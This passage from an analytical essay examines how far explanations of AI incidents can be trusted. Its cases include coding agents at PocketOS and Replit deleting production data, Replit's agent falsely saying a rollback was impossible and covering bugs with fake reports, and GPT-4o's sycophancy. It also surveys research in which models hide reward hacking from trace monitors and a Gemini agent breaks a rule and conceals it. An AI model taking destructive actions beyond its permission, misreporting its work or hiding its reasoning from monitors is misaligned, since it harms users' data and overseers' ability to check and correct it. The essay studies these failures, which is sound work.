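Part of the reply quotes rules the agent had been given, one against guessing and another against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Crane says the rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own. A model can quote its rules correctly without having any information about why it broke them. The git rule doesn't clearly apply, since deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent dealt with this by arguing that the deletion was far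 worse than the rule's own example, a forced overwrite of shared code. That is a reasonable view of the rule's purpose, but it does not show that the agent considered the rule before it acted.

Other statements could be checked against a full log. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it hadn't opened Railway's documentation, and that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane published the delete command and the confession but not the whole session, so outsiders have to rely on his account and the agent's for the rest. These statements are probably true, since Crane had the session and could easily have disproved them.

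The agent also claimed that it expected the deletion to stay within staging and that it wanted to fix the credential problem, but the command doesn't show either. The agent would have sent the same command if it had never considered the deletion's scope, or if it had noticed the risk and gone ahead anyway. Even "guessed" may come from the rule against guessing that opens the reply, in which case the word isn't evidence of what happened before the command.

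The agent's confession also lists four failings without mentioning that it took a token from an unrelated file and used it for something the token's owner had never intended. Crane and Railway both treat that step as central.

Four days after the deletion, Railway gave its version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers. The token had Railway's broadest permission level. Narrower ones existed, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The agent had also used an old route into Railway's system that deleted volumes immediately, whereas the usual dashboard allows 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the same delay to the old route.

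Railway had recovered the data by then. It keeps more backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored everything within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026). Crane had been wrong about the backups, but with good reason, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them.

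| Claim about the PocketOS deletion | Who makes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a valid command to delete the volume | Crane, Abdelwahab | The command itself, which Railway received and carried out |
| The token allowed far more than its purpose required | Crane, Abdelwahab | Railway's permission system |
| The backups were gone | Crane | Nothing: Railway restored the data |
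| Nobody asked for a deletion | The agent, Crane, Abdelwahab | The session transcript would show it, but Crane has not published it in full |
| The agent expected the deletion to affect only staging | The agent | The agent's word |
| The agent was trying to fix the credential problem | The agent, Crane, Abdelwahab | The agent's word, and perhaps unpublished parts of the session |

The supported claims explain the damage well. If the old route had included the 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have undone the deletion itself. If the token had covered only staging, Railway's system would have rejected a command aimed at production. Crane says Railway offered no tokens limited to one environment, but Abdelwahab says it did. Neither the missing delay nor the token's scope explains why the agent tried to delete a volume.

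The accounts agree closely on the agent's motive. The agent wrote that it had decided on its own to "fix" the credential mismatch. Crane also writes that it decided on its own initiative to "fix" the problem, with the same quotation marks around the word. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, and Leib quotes Crane's sentence. The agent's statement may be the only source for what the customer, the supplier and the news organization say about the motive, because Railway could see only the request that reached its servers, and Crane may have taken the motive from the confession.

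The story changed further as it spread. An AI-generated entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", but the agent's own explanation was that it misjudged how far a command would reach. The entry also lists significant data loss and does not mention that Railway restored the data.

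Crane called the incident a failure by Cursor, by Railway and in the design of the backups. His criticisms of Railway were largely right, judging by what Railway then changed. He gives less attention to PocketOS's own part, which included keeping a powerful token in a file the agent could read and having no recent backup elsewhere. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Cooper told ABC News that this was a "rogue customer AI", which places the agent on the customer's side, although he also acknowledged the missing delay. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no reply from either.

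Some journalists doubted the confession from the start. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asked why anyone who had just watched a chatbot help cause a disaster would expect it to assign blame accurately. The writer added that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. This doubt goes a little too far, because much of what the agent wrote was probably accurate. But its accurate statements about rules and commands make its statements about motive seem more credible, and nobody has checked those.

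### Replit: a confession that outsiders could check

Nine months earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted another database and given a longer explanation. In this case, outsiders could check some of its statements against independent evidence, and several were false.

The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was building an app by describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the code, and he posted about it daily. In July 2025 the agent deleted records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The data was real, though heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports the app was a demonstration.

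The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, according to his posts collected in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). He tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that rolling back an app also reverses changes to its database.

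People disagreed about why the agent made this false statement. Lemkin wrote that the agent had lied, and his company's later article, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. SFist's headline, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), describes the falsehood as both unintended (a hallucination) and deliberate (a cover-up).

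Masad's explanation fits the rollback claim better. The agent had openly said it deleted the database, so denying that recovery was possible concealed nothing and made its conduct look worse. A model with no documentation might well write that a deleted database is gone, because without a backup it usually is. Still, nobody has published a test in which the same agent answers correctly once given the documentation. Missing documentation about rollbacks also would not explain the other falsehoods Lemkin complained of that week. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he said the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

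The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds". But Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days, and he estimated that he had lost roughly 100 hours. The phrase is typical of apologies for a ruined database, and the agent may have picked it up from them. News coverage then repeated the claim as fact. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* used it in the headline and reported that Lemkin had spent months on the database.

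The best-known part of the agent's confession is that it "panicked", but its own statements make the story hard to follow. 80 Level reports that the agent first told Lemkin the database appeared empty and something must have cleared the data since his last login. Later it said that it had panicked when it saw the empty database and had run a command that updates a database to match the design in the code. If the database was already empty, this command did not empty it. The agent added that the command had seemed safe because Drizzle, the software that applies such updates, had reported no changes to make. If that report was correct and described the same run, the command should have changed nothing.

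These statements could be consistent if an earlier command wiped the data, or if the first queries came back empty for some other reason, such as a faulty connection, and the damage came later. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell whether either happened. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data, so the agent's account is not the only evidence of the deletion. In his public reply, he discussed safeguards but did not mention panic.

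Lemkin's questions probably shaped the answers too. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even had the agent write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke considers it a bad idea to force a model to admit mistakes. When the preceding text presses a model for admissions, it pushes the model towards producing more of them. Lee's experiment with the three exam answers gives this worry some support, since the models differed far more in how contrite they sounded than their error rates could explain.

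SaaStr's later article puts "panicked" in quotation marks but still uses it to explain why the agent, after seeing empty queries, ran destructive commands on live data. The other main cause it gives is much better supported. Replit used a single database for development and live data, so a mistake made while building the app could affect real records. Replit began separating the two within days, a change that would limit the damage whether the agent had panicked, misread an error message or done something else.

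Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent when it said that it had deleted the database, and would have found that it was wrong. Given Masad's confirmation, he presumably meant that the data was not gone for good. He could have checked that easily by attempting the rollback, but he had no comparable way to check whether the agent had panicked.

### Grok: right about an instruction

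A model's explanation of its behavior is more reliable when the cause is in its prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. When users asked why, Grok told some of them that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. The next day it told the broadcaster CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. That evening, xAI announced that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

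So the first explanation was broadly right, and Grok could reach it just by rereading its instructions. A chatbot's developer writes these instructions, called a system prompt, and the software places them before each conversation. The model processes them again when someone asks for an explanation.

The denial may not have been a lie either. If xAI had removed the instruction by the time CNBC asked, Grok would have had no record of it in a new conversation, so the same question would get a different answer. A user could not tell which answer to believe. Models also invent instructions, especially when a question implies that one exists, and some prompts include an instruction to keep their contents confidential.

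A system prompt does not necessarily identify who wrote it or whether they had permission. Grok attributed the instruction to its creators, which was a natural assumption about any system prompt. xAI said the change broke its internal policies. That claim depends on xAI's records and its word, because the company did not name the person responsible or publish the wording of the change. It promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. After xAI published its account, Grok began telling users that a rogue employee had altered its prompts. Its agreement is not additional evidence, because by then it could have picked up the explanation from posts on X.

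Grok caused a bigger scandal two months later, on 8 July 2025, when it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. It told users that Musk's recent tweaks had loosened its filters. Musk had announced an improved Grok a few days before, so this explanation too was available to anyone who followed the news. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

xAI's account of 12 July was far more technical than the one in May. The company blamed an update to the code that prepares Grok's input, saying the update had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours. It said it had run ablations, which remove parts of a prompt to see which ones matter, and it quoted the lines it held responsible. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another instructed it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.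 The company said these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its other values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

xAI's account is better evidence than a description of what somebody changed, because it identifies particular sentences and reports that the company compared Grok's behaviour with and without them. Other researchers could try the same lines on a model. But xAI did not say how many times it ran each version or how often the hateful replies appeared, so outsiders cannot judge how much each line contributed. A few days before the scandal, xAI had also added a line to Grok's public prompt encouraging politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. It removed that line on 8 July, but did not include it among the lines it later blamed.

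The company also said the cause was independent of the language model behind Grok. That is true in the sense that nobody had retrained the model. It is misleading if readers take it to mean the model played no part, because an instruction to match the tone of a post does not make every model praise Hitler.

### AWS and Kiro: two names for one cause

In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It added that the interruption affected a single service, which customers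 use to review their spending, in one region.

The two accounts are compatible, because the outage depended on both the engineer's permissions and Kiro's choice of repair. Amazon said that Kiro normally asks for authorization before it acts, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The deletion would probably not have gone through with ordinary permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. People who call one of these factors "the cause" are usually picking the one they regard as abnormal or think somebody should have prevented.

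Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is a fair point about the permissions, since an engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment. But an experienced engineer asked to fix a minor fault may very rarely delete the whole environment, even if they could. To find out whether the agent made the outage more likely, researchers would have to compare agents and engineers who do similar work with similar permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and neither side published figures.

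The employees' version also has weaknesses. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the public cannot read the internal review of the outage. One senior employee called the outages entirely foreseeable, but that judgement is easy to make after the event. People in Fischhoff's experiments reliably overestimated how likely an outcome had been once they knew it. The word "decided" may also overstate what the records show. If Kiro's log contains the deletion and a written plan for it, the plan is good evidence of what the agent was doing, but weaker evidence of what made the agent prefer that plan to a safer one.

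"User error" is also an odd name for what Amazon described. The user was an Amazon engineer, and both the agent and the permissions were Amazon's. After the outage, the company changed its own procedures to require peer review for access to production systems. The label may be accurate, but it is also useful to Amazon, which sells Kiro to other businesses, because it implies that the product behaved as designed.

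### OpenAI's second account

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model very sycophantic: it praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and then explained it twice within a week.

OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April. It wrote that the model had become overly supportive and disingenuous because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This cause is plausible, but the post left out what the company had changed and what it knew before the release.

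*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, supplied much of the missing detail. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

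In the second account, OpenAI also described its decision to release the update. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and now called this the wrong decision.

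In the first account, the update looks like a training mistake that became apparent only in use. The second shows that the company had a warning beforehand but lacked a measurement of how serious the problem was. The testers made their remarks before the release, which makes them contemporaneous evidence, although OpenAI chose which ones to report. Hindsight can also make the remarks seem more significant than they were. Testers probably find something slightly off in many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

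OpenAI's second account of the technical cause is more detailed than its first, but not much more certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have" combined to produce the effect. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. The explanation is plausible, since people often approve of answers that flatter them, but the earlier one-sentence explanation was plausible too. Anthropic's 2026 incidents, which a later section covers, show that another round of tests can overturn an equally plausible explanation.

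### How companies explain bad results

Companies have divided up blame this way before. *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) examined the reasons companies gave for their results in letters to shareholders from 1972 and 1974. The companies blamed bad results on outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than they credited such causes for good results. *The Justification of Organizational Performance* (Staw, McKechnie and Puffer, 1983) reported similar self-serving explanations.

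Such a pattern doesn't prove dishonesty. Managers make plans in order to succeed, so they can point to the plan after a good year and look for whatever interfered with it after a bad one. A sincere manager could write the same letters as one protecting the share price. Bettman and Weitz considered both possibilities, and their results did not clearly favour either.

Two of the statements from 2025 and 2026 seem to fit the pattern. Amazon, which made Kiro, attributed the outage to a user, while the chief executive of Railway, which did not make Cursor, spoke of a rogue AI. Agents are unusual in that a company can describe its own as a tool and another company's as a culprit. But two statements are far too few to establish a tendency, and both companies also admitted faults in their own systems. If a cause is convenient for the speaker, that is a reason to look for further evidence, but it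 is not evidence that the cause is wrong.

An explanation that accepts blame may not be accurate either. Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004) found in *Mea Culpa* that companies that blamed bad results on causes within their own control tended to have higher share prices a year later than those that blamed outside events. The researchers suggest that admitting a controllable mistake makes managers look in charge. A company that writes "we made the wrong decision" may therefore be giving the explanation that serves it best, because it implies that a better decision will prevent the next accident.

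Companies publish shareholder letters regularly, so researchers can compare good years with bad ones. The companies involved in these AI incidents gave their accounts only after the incidents became public, in blog posts, social media posts and replies to journalists. A company can word such statements as it likes and does not have to support them with records.

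## Reasoning traces written during the act

The confessions in the PocketOS and Replit cases came after the damage, in answer to a customer's questions, but a reasoning trace is written earlier. In the invented invoice case, the agent might have written "the note lists this file as safe to remove" just before it sent the delete command. Nobody had accused it of anything yet, and it could not have known that the deletion would cause trouble, so neither an angry question nor the outcome could have shaped what it wrote.

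Unlike a later explanation, a trace can also help cause the action, because the model processes the trace before it acts. A sentence about the note in the trace can make the delete command more likely.

But the agent may have been almost certain to delete the file once it had read the note, whatever it wrote in the trace. In that case, the trace contains arguments for a conclusion that was already fixed, and the model rationalized before the act instead of after it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that reasoning written before an answer did not necessarily produce that answer.

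### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in models choosing whether to call a tool. Using a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's activations, they predicted the choice with very high confidence from early activations, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, which flipped the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

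*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a similar experiment with question answering. When the researchers pushed a model towards a wrong answer, some traces contained invented facts that supported it. In others the facts were true but the answer did not follow from them, and many traces had both faults.

Some decisions form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict a model's decision at four points in its trace, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three quarters of the way through, the probes scored no better than about 0.68, roughly what a predictor could achieve from the text alone. At the end of the trace, the score jumped to 0.976. Some of that jump may only reflect what the model had just written, since activations at the end of a trace can contain information copied from the text. Still, the decision does not seem to have been readable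 earlier. An investigator therefore can't assume that a decision came before the reasoning or after it. The same uncertainty applies to the traces of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which a later section covers.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of a trace resembles Eftekharizadeh's test of explanations, except that the trace comes before the answer. Researchers add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. They then take only the cases where the model switches to C and count how many of those traces mention the professor's influence.

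The test's design affects how much a switch to the hinted answer proves. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, on questions the model gets right without them, to avoid mistaking the model's ordinary errors for the effect of the hint. It also favors open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without acknowledging the bias. Those models predated the ones companies now train specifically to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed it was often below 20 per cent. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure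 at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got a similar result with three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. But they dispute what it means, arguing that any explanation in words has to leave things out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

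To test this, they sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance with 16 traces was close to 90 per cent for one model, Gemma-3-4B, and below 50 per cent for the other two. When hints were hidden in metadata or in marks beside an answer, extra samples barely raised the chance. An accident leaves only one trace, and the chance that a single trace mentions the hint may be much lower than 90 per cent. If each trace had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent traces would include at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time.

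Their other, stronger argument is that a hint can act through the trace without appearing in it. The professor's opinion might lead the model to write down only the facts that favour C, and those facts might then lead it to C. Such a trace is part of how the model reached its answer, but it would be of little use to someone trying to find out that the professor's opinion played a role. For an investigator who needs to discover the out-of-date note, an incomplete trace can be as misleading as an unfaithful one.

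### Cutting and editing the trace

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning trace affects a model's answer at all. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions from eight collections, with 100 traces for each question. They cut each trace short at every possible point between sentences, as well as before the first sentence, and asked for an answer based on what was left. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably did not decide the answer.

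The trace changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. The model got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right without a trace, so a trace could do little to improve its accuracy. On the algebra problems, its accuracy rose from 28 to 43 per cent with a trace.

In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into the trace and let the model continue. One problem said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four, or 7.2 per cent of the whole population. The researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the trace. The model then calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. In this case it was clearly using the trace. The two tests ranked the eight collections in almost the same order.

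Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks, perhaps because they could do more of the reasoning without writing it down. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, compared models on commonsense and analytical questions and found that reliance also varied with training. Models distilled from a stronger reasoning model, meaning trained on its output, relied heavily on their traces. The traces of other reasoning models often justified answers the models had already reached.

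If a model gives the same answer after someone edits its reasoning trace, that does not prove it ignores its own reasoning, because it may reject inserted text and still depend on the sentences it wrote itself. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) inserted helpful text into traces and found that the model often stopped reasoning at once, or began the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and returned to its previous line of thought.

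If altering a trace changes the answer, that does not prove the trace is faithful, because text can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that did not mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the traces had affected answers even though they omitted the decisive influence. A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful trace either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models learned school arithmetic from traces that the researchers had swapped between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82 per cent of problems of a familiar kind, but never wrote a valid trace.

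### Asking the question both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models ordinary questions in mirrored pairs instead of using hints or edits. Hints and edits are artificial, and a critic could say that they reveal only how models behave when researchers tamper with them. One pair asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, so one of the two answers must be yes.

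Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. For the first, it correctly reasoned that the river can't be further south because it is in India, in the northern hemisphere, while the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. For the second, it cited the same locations but argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either trace might convince a reader who saw it alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and produced an argument to support that answer.

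The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole type of question, and its errors matched that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
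| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents two pairs. These rates are far lower than the omission rates in hint tests, partly because this test catches only large, consistent contradictions. A model with a steady bias that never produced a contradiction would pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. With the higher limit, it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

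Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the order of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and that the model may then honestly reach a different answer. They consider rationalization more likely because the biases were systematic, and because models sometimes kept to the facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other. Probes also detected part of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began.

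### When the task requires written reasoning

The best argument for trusting traces is that models can't do some calculations without them. A model computes each token with a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and an observer can read them too. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the failures in earlier tests came from tasks the model could do without a trace. When their models needed the trace, monitors that read it performed almost perfectly.

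Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that this holds for some influences but not others. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families difficult classification tasks. In one, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 details about a patient. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a trace. This rules out cases where the model already had the diagnosis and used the trace only to justify it.

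They removed one detail at a time, sampled up to 2,000 traces with and without it, and compared how often the model was right:

minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the detail

If a model diagnoses correctly 50 per cent of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it isn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19 per cent of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never included either as a reason. Models often copied out all the patient's details at the start, but the researchers did not count this as giving a reason.

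The researchers tested whether the model left the patient's sex out of its reasoning and silently factored it in at the end. They took traces written without the detail, stopped them where the model had settled on an answer, and only then supplied the detail. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence had passed through the reasoning itself. It presumably did so by biasing many small steps, but how is still unknown.

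Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become reliable when a model needs many consecutive steps to process the influence. If they are right, a trace is much more likely to reveal a complicated plan to get around a permission than a slight influence from an old note. They tested only harmless influences, on models with up to 31 billion parameters. Their method measures how often a detail mattered across thousands of traces. It can't show whether the detail mattered in a particular trace, which is what someone investigating a single accident wants to know.

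### Training that changes what a trace reveals

Developers can unintentionally make traces less informative. During training, models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. A developer who sees a model discuss such shortcuts in its trace may want to penalize the model. But if the penalty depends on the trace, the model can avoid it by no longer mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, as well as by no longer taking them.

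Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a small run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reported that the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent during training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

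Anyone monitoring only the model's words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the suspicious features, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459.

In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although the evidence comes from very few runs. This explanation also fits earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who found that models under too much pressure of this kind learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

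Accidentally grading reasoning traces does not always do measurable damage. OpenAI also found that it had mistakenly graded traces during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made them much less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agreed. Its author wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news had caused him. OpenAI's result is compatible with Google's, since the grading pressure may have differed in strength and duration.

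Training can make reasoning traces less useful to a monitor even without penalties. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), researchers found this after training models on mathematical reasoning they had rewritten in the voices of various personas, although the training concerned only style. Side tasks that needed a lot of reasoning remained easier to spot, as did activity in longer agent sessions. Prompts that asked for transparency made the traces somewhat more useful again.

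A model that can control the style of its trace may be able to control the content as well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the general lack of such control as reassuring. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, with very strong control over its traces. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test did not exist yet. A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning appears in the trace. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. The more reasoning a model can do this way, the weaker the argument that hard tasks force it to write its reasoning down.

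An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how much weight to give a trace that mentions no shortcut. Somebody searching the traces for shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of Google's run and more than one in three by the end, and could not have learned this from the traces alone. The investigator needs to know whether any reward or penalty depended on the trace, even by accident, and whether the model learned from traces that somebody had rewritten. Usually only the developer has this information.

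### Facts that no log holds

Traces can still settle questions that a record of commands leaves open. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Gemini 3 agent, built from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its trace, the agent identified a rule in its instructions that covered the situation and noted that it could comply by declining the task. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user, and reasoned about the concealment in the trace.

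A log of the agent's actions would show that it broke the rule and sent the user a misleading message, but the log would look the same if the model had overlooked the rule. The reasoning trace makes it very hard to maintain that the model overlooked it. This affects the choice of repair, because a clearer instruction might help a model that missed the rule but not one that had understood it. The trace does not establish why the model preferred to break the rule, because the model may have made the choice first and written its justifications afterward.

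The same kind of evidence could have helped in the PocketOS case, where the delete command alone does not show what the agent expected. If the trace written before the command contained "this volume is only used by staging", it would lend some support to the agent's later claim that it had guessed. Crane has not published any such passage.

What a trace mentions is therefore better evidence than what it omits. A model that writes about a rule has processed it, even if it then acted for some other reason, but a model that doesn't mention a note may have either ignored or followed it. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out. Bürger and colleagues cite work in which monitors that read leading models' traces caught cheating on programming tasks with high reliability.

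### Raw traces and summaries

Most of these experiments used the raw trace, which customers of the largest companies generally don't see. Anthropic and OpenAI instead return a summary, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the hidden reasoning with the summary for several Claude models and found that the reasoning was about five times as long.

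A raw trace also shows the order in which the model wrote its answer and its reasoning. In 9 of 18 traces on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it. It may have remembered some of the answers, or worked them out without writing the steps down. In either case, a summary that presented only the derivation would make it look as if the written derivation had led to the answer.

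A summary is therefore a second model's account of the first model's trace, even though it appears on the screen while the agent is working. It can omit a detail from the trace or make a hesitant passage sound firm. If the summary of the invoice agent's reasoning doesn't mention the out-of-date note, a customer without the raw trace can't tell whether the agent or the summarizing model left it out.

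## Logs, versions and other records that must be kept

The customer needs the raw trace to find out whether the agent or the summarizing model left the note out, and the developer can supply the trace only if it kept a copy. Software continuously produces most of the evidence about an AI incident, and that evidence also disappears unless somebody arranged to save it before anything went wrong.

### What each record can settle

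The table goes through the main records, with the invoice agent as the example.

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The text the agent received and the text it wrote | Which part of the input made a difference |
| System prompt | Whether an instruction was in force that day | Who approved it, and whether the agent would have gone wrong without it |
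| Retrieved documents | Whether the agent opened the out-of-date note, and the note's wording at the time | Whether the agent acted on the note |
| Tool calls and results | Which command deleted the invoices, when, and what response came back | What the agent expected the command to do |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could delete files, and under whose account | Why it used that power on the invoices |
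| Model version | Whether a later test uses the model that did the damage | Why that version behaves as it does |
| Sampling settings | How much room there was for chance in the agent's choices | Whether the deletion was a fluke or a habit |
| Compaction summaries | What the agent still had to work from late in the session | What the summary dropped, unless the original transcript survives |
| Weights (the model's learned parameters) | Whether anyone can still rerun and measure the exact model | How training produced the behaviour |
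| Training changes | What the developer altered between two versions | Which alteration mattered |
| The company's dated messages and decisions | What staff knew and decided before the deletion | What they discussed without writing it down |

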